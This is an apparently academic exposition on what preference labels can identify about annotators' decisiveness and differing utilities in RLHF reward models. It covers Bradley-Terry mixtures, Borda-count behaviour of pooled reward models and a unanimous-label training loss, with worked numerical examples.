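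The difficulty is greatest when annotators specialise. Suppose a pharmacist labels only medical answers and a poet labels only poems, and the pharmacist's log-odds are usually twice as large. She may be twice as decisive, or the medical answers may differ twice as much in quality as the poems. An estimate of their relative decisiveness depends on how comparable the reward model's quality scores are between medicine and poetry.

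The simulations in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* used separate pairs for each annotator, and the method recovered the direction of each annotator's labels. When the reversing annotator's true β was −0.5 or −0.25 instead of −1, the estimate was also proportionally smaller in magnitude. But the learner used the same formula that had generated the true rewards, with 16 unknown weights. In the robot experiments, which used neural networks, the method correctly separated the reliable, random and reversing annotators. However, the true β's were only 1, 0 and −1, so these experiments are weak evidence that the method can measure finer differences between people.

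### Dull perception or wrong labels

Crowd-BT, introduced earlier, can explain the same choices without any difference in β. Xi Chen and colleagues proposed the model in 2013 for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons. In it, annotators differ only in their mislabelling probability, 1 − q_k.

Under Crowd-BT, the two annotators who pick response a 73% and 88% of the time might perceive the same difference, with log-odds of 2, while the first reports the wrong answer 20% of the time. We can distinguish this from a lower β by using an easier pair. On a pair with twice the gap, the second annotator would pick the better response 98% of the time. The first would pick it 88% of the time if her β is half as large, but only 79% of the time if she mislabels a fifth of her answers. About 50 independent judgements would be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

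Xu and colleagues argue that Crowd-BT suits careless or malicious workers but not language-model judges. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* tried both models with the same reward network on the walking task. The version with mislabelling probabilities learned more slowly and levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for the full method with signed β's. We can't tell from this result which model describes people better, because the annotators were simulated using β's.

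The heterogeneous Thurstone model, published by Tao Jin and colleagues in 2020, is closer to the judge-aware model. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the Thurstone model also gives each annotator a signed factor, and Jin and colleagues recognised that reversing all the signs leaves the data unchanged. Their general approach allows different noise curves. If the noise is normal instead of logistic, choice rates of 73% and 88% imply that the second annotator is 1.9 times as decisive as the first, instead of twice as decisive.

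### When dissent looks like indecision

All these comparisons of decisiveness assume that the annotators have the same utilities. If they don't, an annotator with firm but different preferences can appear indecisive.

Suppose a model fitted to a large panel's comparisons gives each of many pairs a utility gap of 1. A new annotator's log-odds of picking the panel's favourite are +3 on half of the pairs and −3 on the other half. She therefore picks it 95% of the time on the first half and 5% on the second, or 50% overall. A single β fitted to her choices by maximum likelihood has to match this overall rate, so it is 0. Someone who chose at random would get the same estimate, even though she is as decisive as an annotator with a β of 3 who always shares the panel's view.

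Milder dissent has a similar effect. The table shows the fitted β of an annotator whose log-odds are always either 3 or −3.

| Share of pairs on which she disagrees with the panel | Fitted β |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | −1.0, if negative values are allowed |

An annotator who disagrees about one pair in four therefore looks only a third as decisive as she is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* includes a simulation close to this case, in which one annotator answered correctly half the time and reversed her answers the other half, at random. The method gave her a β near zero. A real dissenter's reversals would follow a pattern, such as preferring shorter answers when the question is medical, but a single β can't represent it.

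The same doubt applies to Xu and colleagues' least discriminating judges. One of these was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with a β of 0.046, and they describe its labels as close to random noise. But they ran all the judges at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a language model's output. They were also ranking language models, with different questions in different comparisons, so a low β means that a judge did not consistently favour the same models across questions. It might still have given the same verdict every time on any one question. A judge that always chose the first answer on the page would also get a β near zero.

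Agreement can be misleading too. In the mixed panel of eight, the two judges with the highest β's were both from Moonshot AI. A taste that only related judges share could raise both β's, much like the shared preference for length described earlier. Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent and leave shared biases to future work.

With enough data, we can test the assumption of shared utilities. If it holds, the ratio between two annotators' log-odds is the same on every pair, so an annotator who is twice as decisive as another on one pair is twice as decisive on all of them. With N items and K annotators, separate Bradley-Terry fits have K(N − 1) free parameters, while the shared model has (N − 1) + (K − 1). The difference, (K − 1)(N − 2), is the number of independent restrictions we can test. For 10 items and 5 annotators there are 32. For a single pair there are none,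 so we can't tell from the example at the start of this section whether its two annotators share a preference.

Overall disagreement rates don't show whether annotators have different preferences or are just indecisive. Freedman and colleagues cite three early RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If everyone shared the same utilities and had the same β, log-odds between about 1.1 and 1.9 on a typical pair would produce these rates. A group of very decisive people with different preferences could produce them too. Asking the same person about the same pair twice would help distinguish these cases. An annotator with log-odds of 3 or −3 would repeat her answer 91% of the time, while one who chose at random would repeat it 50% of the time.

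## What can be identified when annotators also disagree?

If annotators have different utilities, we can still infer from each one's choices how she ranks the responses and the relative sizes of her utility gaps. But if her choices are more consistent than another annotator's, we can no longer tell whether she is more decisive or has larger utility gaps. In the previous section, we could compare two annotators' decisiveness because they shared a utility gap, which cancelled when we divided one's log-odds by the other's. If their gaps differ, that ratio depends on the gaps as well as on decisiveness.

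### One free scale per annotator

Each annotator k has her own utility function u_k as well as her own β_k. The proof for a single annotator applies to each of them, so we can multiply u_k by any positive number c_k and divide β_k by it without changing any choice probability. When the annotators shared a utility function, the same c had to apply to all of them, but here we can choose each c_k independently.

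With N responses and K annotators, the log-odds contain K(N − 1) independent numbers. The unknowns are K(N − 1) utility gaps and K values of β, so the data are K numbers short of determining them, however many labels each annotator gives. When the annotators shared a utility function, the data were only one number short.

Suppose Ana's log-odds are 1 for a over b and 2 for b over c, while Ben's are 3 and 1. We can infer that the difference between b and c is twice as big as the one between a and b for Ana, and a third as big for Ben. But we can't tell which of them prefers a to b more strongly, because Ben's log-odds of 3 could come from a gap of 3 and a β of 1, or from a gap of 0.1 and a β of 30.

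The same doubt remains if Ben's log-odds are three times Ana's on every pair. This pattern passes the earlier test for shared utilities, but Ben would make exactly the same choices whether he were three times as decisive as Ana or equally decisive and cared three times as much about everything. Although the test can show that two annotators have different preferences, passing it doesn't establish that they feel equally strongly about the preferences they share.

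### Three answers from the same weights

Suppose each response has a score for accuracy and a score for brevity, and an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of the two. We fit a separate reward model to each annotator's labels. Ana's weights are (2, 1) and Ben's are (4, 4). The table gives three ways to decide which of them cares more about accuracy.

| Treatment of the weights | Ana | Ben | Who cares more about accuracy? |
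|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as fitted | (2, 1) | (4, 4) | Ben |
| Divide by the accuracy weight | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | Neither |
| Scale the vector to length 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) | Ana |

Each treatment makes a different assumption about decisiveness. Leaving the weights unchanged assumes that Ana and Ben have the same β. Dividing by the accuracy weight assumes that accuracy matters equally to both, which implies that Ben is twice as decisive as Ana. Scaling the weights to length 1 implies that he is about 2.5 times as decisive. The labels fit all three assumptions equally well. They also fit the assumption that Ben is ten times as decisive, in which case he cares much less than Ana about both features.

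The labels do determine how each annotator trades one feature against the other. Ana would give up two points of brevity for one point of accuracy, and Ben would give up only one. These rates are the same in every row of the table.

The choice of treatment affects decisions once a developer combines the two annotators' weights. Suppose one response is 1 point more accurate and the other is 1.3 points briefer. If we add the fitted weights, the briefer response wins by 6.5 to 6. If we first divide each annotator's weights by their own accuracy weight, the more accurate response wins by 2 to 1.95. It also wins if we first scale each annotator's weight vector to length 1. A personalised reward model that only ranks responses for Ana avoids the problem, because her ranking doesn't depend on her scale.

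### Money as a common unit

Economists who study travel have a natural candidate for a common unit. They ask people to choose between journeys that differ in cost, duration and number of changes, and they want to know how much people would pay to save a minute. One approach is to estimate a weight for each attribute and then divide by the weight on cost. Another is to write the utility of a journey as

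w × (cost + v × minutes + z × changes),

where w is the weight on cost, a negative number, and v and z are the amounts a person would pay to avoid one minute and one change. Economists call this second form "willingness-to-pay space". It does with cost what we did with accuracy in the table's middle row.

Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, argues that the second form merely rewrites the first, like measuring time in hours instead of minutes, although many applied papers treat the two as rival models. If the weights don't vary randomly between people, both forms give the same likelihood, willingness to pay and standard errors. Any attribute, not just cost, can serve as the unit.

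Prices in pounds are easy to compare between people, even though a pound may not matter equally to everyone. Suppose that, for a traveller on an average income, each extra pound lowers the log-odds of choosing a journey by 0.5 and each extra minute lowers them by 0.1. She would pay 20p to save a minute. For a richer traveller, the figures are 0.25 and 0.1, so he would pay 40p. Two explanations fit his choices exactly. Money may matter half as much to him as to her, while time matters the same and he is equally decisive. Or money may matter the same to both, while time matters twice as much to him and he is half as decisive, which reduces his figures from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.25 and 0.1.

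Hess compares two specifications that correspond to these accounts. In one, income reduces the weight on cost, and in the other it increases the weight on everything else. They imply the same willingness to pay at the same parameter values but predict different choice probabilities. Hess notes in a footnote that we can use this difference to tell them apart only if we assume that everyone has the same error variance, which in our terms means the same β.

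Such a unit also fails for anyone who doesn't care about it. A traveller who ignores cost has no finite willingness to pay, and one who nearly ignores it has a very large one that is hard to estimate. Chatbot answers have no price, so a developer would have to use another feature as the unit, and some annotators might ignore that one too. The choice of unit would also change how annotators compare. If we divide by the brevity weight instead of the accuracy weight, Ana's weights become (2, 1) and Ben's (1, 1), and Ana appears to care twice as much about accuracy as Ben does.

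### Scale and taste across a population

Choice surveys often ask each person only a few questions, so economists estimate how the weights vary across a population instead of fitting each person separately. They distinguish variation in "scale", which corresponds to our β, from variation in "taste", which corresponds to the utilities. The generalised multinomial logit model of Fiebig and colleagues (2010) includes both. In 2012, Hess and Rose asked whether models of this type can separate the two kinds of variation.

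A person's weights are her scale multiplied by her tastes. If a model already lets the weights follow any joint distribution, giving people different scales adds no new distributions. A separate scale can improve the fit only if the model restricts how tastes vary, and that restriction then determines how much variation the model attributes to scale.

Suppose that annotators with large accuracy weights also tend to have large brevity weights. If we assume that tastes are independent, we have to attribute this pattern to variation in decisiveness, but if we allow tastes to be correlated, we can attribute it to some people caring more about everything. Hess reports that Hess and Train made a similar observation in 2017. If people's valuations in money are independent of each other and of the weight on cost, the only remaining correlation between their weights acts like variation in scale.

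Hess lists four studies in which separate weights fit better and four in which willingness-to-pay space did, and attributes the differences to the assumed distributions. Assuming independence, for example, means something different in each form. If the value of a minute is independent of the weight on cost, people who care more about cost also tend to care more about time. They tend to put a lower value on a minute if the weights on time and cost are independent instead. When the logarithms of the two independent quantities have equal spread, the resulting correlation is 0.71 between the logarithms of the cost and time weights in the first case, and −0.71 between the logarithms of the cost weight and the value of a minute in the second. If all the coefficients are lognormal and may be freely correlated, the two forms become the same model again.

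The same problem could arise in a reward model if a developer gave each annotator a personal utility function and a personal β, with a prior distribution for each. The software would return an estimate of every β, but the likelihood is the same for every way of dividing an annotator's log-odds between the utility function and β, so the priors alone would determine the division.

### Labels without names

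So far we have known which annotator gave each label. Without names, as we saw, disagreement between people and individual uncertainty can look alike.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows exactly how much anonymous labels leave undetermined for a single pair. Suppose that 73% of the labels favour response a. Every annotator may pick a 73% of the time, or 73% of them may always pick a while the rest always pick b. If annotators are forced to choose, as many as 54% may have no preference and toss a coin, while the other 46% always pick a. Half of the coin-tossers would also pick a, giving 73% in total. Anonymous choices determine only the average probability of picking a, so even unlimited data would not rule out any of these cases.

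Asking the same person twice would again help. Two different annotators would disagree 39% of the time in all three cases, but one annotator's two answers would differ 39% of the time if everyone is equally uncertain, and never if people have firm and opposing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates is half the variance between annotators' average answers, counting a choice of a as 1 and a choice of b as −1. The gap therefore measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. It doesn't show which side cares more, because the scale of each side's preferences is still undetermined.

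### Recovering groups of annotators

Anonymous labels can reveal more if they cover several pairs and the annotators fall into a few groups. With two groups, the probability of choosing a over b is

ωσ(u₁(a) − u₁(b)) + (1 − ω)σ(u₂(a) − u₂(b)),

where ω is the first group's share of the labels and each group's β is already included in its utilities. Statisticians call this a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

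With four responses there are six pairs, and so six choice probabilities, but there are seven unknowns (three utility gaps in each group, and ω), so the data can't determine all of them. With five responses there are ten probabilities and nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used algebraic geometry in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* to prove that for five or more items the solution is nearly always unique, apart from which group we call the first. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameters.

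One exception occurs when the two groups are equally large and have exactly opposite utilities. Every pair then splits 50–50, however strongly the groups feel. A 51–49 division between the groups avoids this exception in theory but helps little in practice. Suppose we know the groups' sizes and want to know whether their log-odds on a pair are 1 and −1 or 3 and −3. The larger group's favourite would get 50.5% of the labels in the first case and 50.9% in the second, so we would need about 49,000 labels on that pair to tell the cases apart with 95% confidence.

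The theorem also assumes only two groups. With three, the same counting argument shows that fewer than seven responses are not enough. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a paper on training language models for users who disagree, proves a limit on what can be learned without information about the annotators, and does so without limiting the number of groups. It shows that no method that chooses its estimate by minimising an average loss over the data can then reliably learn how much the reward gap for a pair varies between people. These methods include the usual way of fitting a reward model.

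Pairwise choices can identify the preferences of different groups of annotators if we assume enough structure, such as two Bradley-Terry groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of preferences among different annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. This is too strong as a general rule, but more plausible when annotators may differ in any way at all. Raheja and Pochhi credit the result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026). According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), that paper argues that pairwise choices mix up the preferences of different groups in ways that we can't undo without additional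 structure.

Rankings of three responses can distinguish populations that pairwise choices can't. In one population, half of the annotators rank the responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but b never comes first in the first population and comes first a third of the time in the second. However, indifferent annotators who rank the responses at random would also produce all six rankings equally often. A single ranking from each person can't distinguish this indifference from firm disagreement, but asking each person to rank the responses twice could.

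Ordinary reward-model data are further from the ideal than any of these examples. Each response usually appears in just one comparison, so there are no sets of five responses in which every pair has a known choice probability. Finding groups therefore depends on features that different responses share. Even if this succeeds, it recovers each group's utilities multiplied by that group's β. Each group's scale remains free, so we still can't say which group cares more.

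### Attention that varies between comparisons

All of this assumes that an annotator's β is the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* drops the assumption and lets the log-odds for a pair be

η + β[u(a) − u(b)],

where β depends on how much attention the pair receives and η is a leaning towards one response that has nothing to do with its quality, such as a habit of choosing the one on the left. The paper shows how little the choices then determine.

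Without an assumption about how β varies between pairs, only the ranking of the responses can be identified. Suppose Ana's log-odds are 1 for a over b and 2 for b over c, which add up to 3 for a over c. If β is constant, her utilities are proportional to 3, 2 and 0. But utilities of 3, 1 and 0 fit just as well if her β is 0.5 for the first pair, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. With suitable values of β, any utilities that put the three responses in the same order would fit.

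If we allow leanings as well, the choices no longer determine the ranking either. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3, which make c the best response, fit the same choices with a β of 1 throughout and leanings of 2, 4 and 6. In general, we can pick any utilities and attention levels, then set each leaning to make up the difference. A larger network or more labels can't help, because all these combinations predict the same choices.

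An even split of labels is therefore ambiguous, because the two responses may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few annotators notice. Even when we know how much attention a pair receives, we need more labels if that attention is low. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that when β × gap is small, the number of labels needed to identify the better response grows at least in proportion to 1/(β × gap)², so halving attention means collecting about four times as many labels.

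Uneven attention can also put the wrong response first in the ranking. In the paper's example, a, b and c have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators choose the better response in each pair more often than not. The difference between b and c is easy to see, but a's advantages are not. Annotators choose a over b 60% of the time, a over c 60% of the time and b over c 88% of the time. If each pair receives the same number of labels, the plain Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses by their total wins. Response b's win rates are 40% against a and 88% against c, which add up to 1.28, while a's add up to 1.20, so the model ranks b first.

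There is better evidence that β varies between people than that it varies between pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the size of each gap was known and each person's β could be estimated directly from their choices. The values ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. This sixfold difference would also make β vary between pairs in any dataset where different people judge different pairs.

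For language models, the paper checks votes from Chatbot Arena for cycles in the log-odds that no single set of scores can reproduce. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, versus an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true. Chance alone would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time, but that probability rose to 6% when the analysis counted ties as half a win for each side. The misfit was also small. Because the votes came from many people with many different prompts, differences in taste could have produced the cycles without any variation in attention.

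### Difficulty or disagreement

Economists have the same problem when they try to measure how hard two options are to compare. In a snack experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If choices depended only on the options' positions on a single utility scale, KitKat would be further above fruit snacks than above M&M's, so people should have chosen it over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. One possible explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare.

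*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows that disagreement can explain the same figures. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and people have the following rankings.

| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

KitKat then beats M&M's among 58%, 23% and 3% of people, which makes 84%, and the other two figures also come out right.

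Disagreement can't explain every pattern of choices, however, so we can test whether it explains the observed one. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time and a beats c only 60% of the time. If each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, we can treat every choice as coming from a ranking drawn at random from that person's possible rankings. At least 80% of all the rankings must put a above b and b above c, so a must beat c at least 80% of the time, whatever mixture of people we have. The observed 60% would therefore be evidence that a and c are hard to compare. Three equal groups with different rankings can explain a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two-thirds of the time, but a single person who merely finds some pairs difficult can't.

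Si's test applies this reasoning without assuming the logistic curve. It measures how far the observed choice rates lie from the nearest rates that some mixture of people could produce, then checks whether sampling error could explain the gap. In both the snack experiment and another in which people judged how similar images were, disagreement alone explained the departures from a single utility scale well. It accounted for more of the real data than difficulty alone did, even though it is the more restrictive theory and rules out more patterns in random data. The comparisons may still have differed in difficulty, because disagreement can produce some of the same patterns.

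The same reasoning makes it unclear how to read the example in which b overtook a. The choice rates of 60%, 60% and 88% could come from annotators who all agree that a is best but often fail to notice why. They could also come from annotators who never make a mistake, if 48% rank the responses a, b, c, 12% rank them a, c, b, and 40% rank them b, c, a. In the first case, a reward model that puts b on top has made an error. In the second, it has ranked a response that 12% of annotators put last above one that 40% put last, which many would consider a reasonable compromise.

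## How does decisiveness enter a reward model trained on pooled labels?

When developers pool labels, annotators who choose consistently shift the fitted reward further towards their own preferences than annotators who waver. This influence is limited because each label counts as only one vote, even from someone who picks the same response every time. A small decisive group can therefore outweigh a larger hesitant one, but not a larger group that is just as decisive.

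### Two responses

Suppose many annotators label the same pair, and each gives the same number of labels. Annotator k picks a with probability P_k = σ(β_k[u_k(a) − u_k(b)]). Let P̄ be the average of these probabilities. With enough labels, a share P̄ of them favour a, and a reward gap of z has an average loss of

−P̄ ln σ(z) − (1 − P̄) ln σ(−z).

The slope of this loss is σ(z) − P̄, so the loss is smallest where σ(z) = P̄. The fitted gap is therefore

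r(a) − r(b) = ln(P̄/(1 − P̄)).

This is the log-odds of the average probability, which generally differs from the average of the annotators' log-odds. The two nearly agree when all the log-odds are small, because σ(x) is then close to 1/2 + x/4, a straight line. In that case

r(a) − r(b) ≈ average of β_k[u_k(a) − u_k(b)],

and doubling an annotator's β doubles her contribution, just as doubling her utility gap would. For larger log-odds the curve flattens. An annotator whose log-odds rise from 3 to 6 picks her favourite 99.8% of the time instead of 95.3%, which hardly changes the average.

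Suppose 60% of annotators favour a with log-odds of 0.4, and 40% favour b with log-odds of 3. Members of the majority pick a 59.9% of the time and members of the minority pick it 4.7% of the time, so

P̄ = 0.6 × 0.599 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.378.

The fitted gap is −0.50, so the model ranks b above a even though most annotators prefer a. If both groups had log-odds of size 1, P̄ would be 0.546 and the gap would be +0.19, so the model would rank a above b.

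We can measure each annotator's pull by how far her probability lies from 50%. This distance is 9.9 percentage points for a member of the majority and 45.3 for a member of the minority, so the minority member counts for 4.6 times as much. Her log-odds are 7.5 times as large as the majority member's, so the flattening has removed part of her advantage. In the table, the majority's log-odds stay at 0.4 while the minority's vary. The last column shows the result of fitting a separate reward to each annotator and averaging the rewards, which puts no cap on an annotator's pull.

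| Minority's log-odds for b | Pooled probability of a | Pooled reward gap | Average of separate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52.0% | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 46.7% | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 37.8% | −0.50 | −0.96 |
| 6 | 36.0% | −0.57 | −2.16 |

However decisive the minority becomes, the pooled gap cannot fall below −0.58, while the average of the separate gaps has no lower limit. The minority wins here only because the majority does not always pick a. If it did, a would receive at least 60% of the labels and therefore the higher reward.

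None of these figures depend on why the minority's log-odds are 3. Suppose utilities are in common units and the majority has a utility gap of 0.4 and a β of 1. If the minority has a gap of 3 and a β of 1, b has the higher average utility by 0.96. If the minority has a gap of 0.3 and a β of 10, a has the higher average utility by 0.12. The reward model puts b ahead by 0.50 in both cases.

Disagreement also makes reward gaps smaller. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* approximates the pooled probability by

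P̄ ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m) × V,

where m is the average of the annotators' log-odds, V is their variance and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Since σ″ is negative when m is positive and positive when m is negative, variance moves the pooled probability towards 50%. In the 60/40 example, m is −0.96 and V is 2.77. Ignoring the variance would give a probability of 27.7% for a, and the correction raises this to 40.1%, reasonably close to the true 37.8%.

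### Three or more responses

With two responses, some reward gap always reproduces the pooled probability exactly. With three, there may be no set of rewards that reproduces all the pooled probabilities, even if every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally large groups in which every annotator has a β of 1.

| Utility | a | b | c |
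|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the pooled labels, a beats b 49.8% of the time, b beats c 52.0% of the time and a beats c 57.5% of the time. The first two figures correspond to log-odds of −0.01 and 0.08. If a single set of rewards fitted the data, the log-odds for a over c would be the sum of these two, so a would beat c only 51.8% of the time.

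Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry loss selects the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can match every true probability, the weights don't matter with unlimited data, because every divergence can be zero at once. Otherwise, training still produces rewards, but they are a compromise that fits common pairs better than rare ones.

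The choice of pairs can even reverse the ranking. In the example above, suppose a and b are equally common in the data and c is rare. When c makes up 2% of the responses that annotators see, the fitted reward ranks b above a, which matches their direct comparison. At 4%, it ranks a above b, because a does better against c. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels with the same mix of pairs wouldn't correct the ranking at 4%.

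Decisiveness can reverse the ranking too. When the three responses are equally common, a ranks above b, but halving every annotator's decisiveness, β, reverses that order. For a single annotator, halving β is equivalent to a change of units, but in a pool it also changes how strongly the cap binds. The pooled log-odds then behave more like averages, so b ranks above a because its average utility is higher.

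A single set of rewards can fit the labels well on average and still rank nearly tied responses in the wrong order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that when log-odds are small, using a single set of rewards loses information equal to about one-eighth of the average squared error in the log-odds. In the example, with the three pairs equally common, the loss is about 0.001 bits per comparison. In the Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier, the best single set of scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, part of which was sampling noise.

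### The Borda count

The plain Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their total wins when every pair is equally common. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this holds for pooled labels from annotators with different preferences, provided the reward can take any value for each response. The paper calls the average probability that a response beats the others its Borda count, after an equivalent voting rule.

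The proof sets the slope of the loss with respect to each reward to zero. For every response a, this gives

sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of P̄(a over c).

The model's predicted number of wins for each response must therefore equal its actual number of wins. Because σ is increasing, a response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank responses by their actual number of wins. This ranking also holds when the loss includes an L2 penalty on the rewards.

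In a Borda election with N candidates, a voter gives N − 1 points to her favourite, N − 2 to the next and so on down to 0. With noisy annotators the points become fractions, and response a receives P_k(a over b) points from annotator k for each rival b. The two probabilities for each pair add up to 1, so every annotator gives out the same total, N(N − 1)/2 points. A very decisive annotator spreads her points from 0 to N − 1, while one who chooses almost at random gives every response about (N − 1)/2 and so has little effect on the ranking.

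Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each annotator's ranking of all the responses. The size of a utility matters only through its effect on this percentile. In their example, 60% of people value a at 10, b at 3 and c at 2. Another 30% value a at 0, b at 3 and c at 2, and the remaining 10% value a at 0, b at 1 and c at 2. The average utility is 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and 60% of people prefer a to each of the others. But 90% prefer b to c, which gives b the highest Borda count, 0.60 to a's 0.57 if each response also counts as tying with itself. If the first group valued a at 3.1 instead of 10, the labels would be the same.

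Response a in this example is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response head-to-head. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out, Borda's rule can fail to select such a winner, and reward models trained on pooled labels inherit this flaw.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda counts rank responses in the same order as average utility if differences between annotators act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Annotators who share one utility function and perceive it with equal noise meet this condition. The condition fails when some annotators like long answers and others dislike them, because an annotator who values one long answer more than average also values the others more, and annotators differ less over short answers.

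*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the Borda result to data in which some responses are more common than others. A response's Borda count is then its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the data, which is why the share of c mattered in the earlier example. The extension also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

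The same paper tested how often the choice of opponents could change the ranking of answers, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. It estimated each political group's rewards from the shares of its members who gave each answer, then calculated Borda counts for different mixtures of opponents. The ranking could change in 306 questions (20%), and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the opponents' probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. The groups and their answers were real, but nobody had compared the answers in pairs, so the figures show what could happen with realistic disagreement rather than how often it happens in RLHF.

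Actual reward models follow the Borda count only approximately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives two reasons: the data contain a small sample of the possible comparisons, and the reward model must use shared features to judge responses that nobody has compared.

### Why the average can't be recovered

No algorithm can find each response's average utility from the same pooled labels, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with two small populations. Response a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. If people always choose what they prefer, the labels split 50–50 in both populations, although b has the higher average in the first and a in the second.

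The annotators in this example never make mistakes, but the problem remains even if their choices are noisy in a way that reflects the sizes of their utility gaps. Proposition 5.1 of *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that no algorithm can reliably learn from anonymous labels how the average utilities rank the responses. This holds for any population with at least two types of annotator and any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility gaps. "Reliably" means only that, for any given averages, some fixed number of labels is enough to beat random guessing by some margin, however the utilities vary between people.

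One of the paper's proofs starts with any population and a number γ above 1. It multiplies everyone's utilities by γ, then adds people who are indifferent between all the responses until the original people make up only 1/γ of the total. The average utilities don't change, because the two factors cancel. But the indifferent people choose between responses at random, and as γ grows they supply nearly all the labels.

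The table applies this to a population in which everyone starts with log-odds of 0.4 for a over b. The last column gives the number of labels needed to tell the result from coin tosses with 95% confidence.

| γ | Share with a preference | Their log-odds | Pooled probability of a | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.4 | 59.9% | about 100 |
| 100 | 1% | 40 | 50.5% | about 38,000 |
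| 1,000 | 0.1% | 400 | 50.05% | about 3.8 million |

The average utility gap is 0.4 in every row, but no fixed number of labels is enough for all of them. A population with any other ranking could have produced the same coin tosses. An algorithm that meets the requirement would therefore have to output every ranking with better-than-chance probability on the same data, which is impossible because the probabilities of the different rankings can't add up to more than 1.

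The proposition holds even if all annotators are equally decisive. If everyone had a β of 1, the cap would still hide how strongly the most committed annotators feel. Differences in β add another problem, because even if we could recover the average log-odds, they would no longer equal the average utility gap.

The proof uses annotators with extreme preferences, but even with milder ones, the response with the lower average log-odds can get most of the labels when the split is close. If 70% of annotators have log-odds of 1 for a and 30% have log-odds of 3 for b, a gets 52.6% of the labels although the average log-odds favour b by 0.2. If everyone instead had log-odds of 0.104 for a, a would get the same share, but the average would favour a. Larger majorities are more informative. If no annotator's log-odds exceed 3 in either direction, a response that gets more than 56.3% of the pooled labels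 must also have the higher average log-odds.

### Using only unanimous labels

Developers can remove the cap if they know which type of annotator gave each label. Suppose one annotator of each type labels the same pair, and we keep the result only if they all agree. If they choose independently, the odds that they agree on a rather than b are the product of their individual odds. The log-odds are therefore

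sum over k of β_k[u_k(a) − u_k(b)].

Dividing the sum of the annotators' log-odds by the number of annotators gives their average log-odds. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* builds a training loss on this fact and proves that the loss recovers the best policy for the average reward, assuming that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model and that all annotator types are equally common.

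For the 60/40 example we can use five annotators, three with log-odds of 0.4 for a and two with log-odds of 3 for b. When all five agree, the log-odds that they chose a are 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 3 = −4.8, or −0.96 per annotator, which matches the result of averaging separately fitted rewards. But they all agree only 6% of the time, so the method discards 94% of the labelled pairs. The paper proves that with more than three types, every loss of this general kind that recovers the best policy must discard pairs on which annotators disagree.

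The paper tested the idea on real chatbot responses with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on ordinary pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. The gain for DPO was similar, from 67.4% to 71.7%. To build the unanimous dataset, the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed. People would have to judge many pairs several times to produce the same data.

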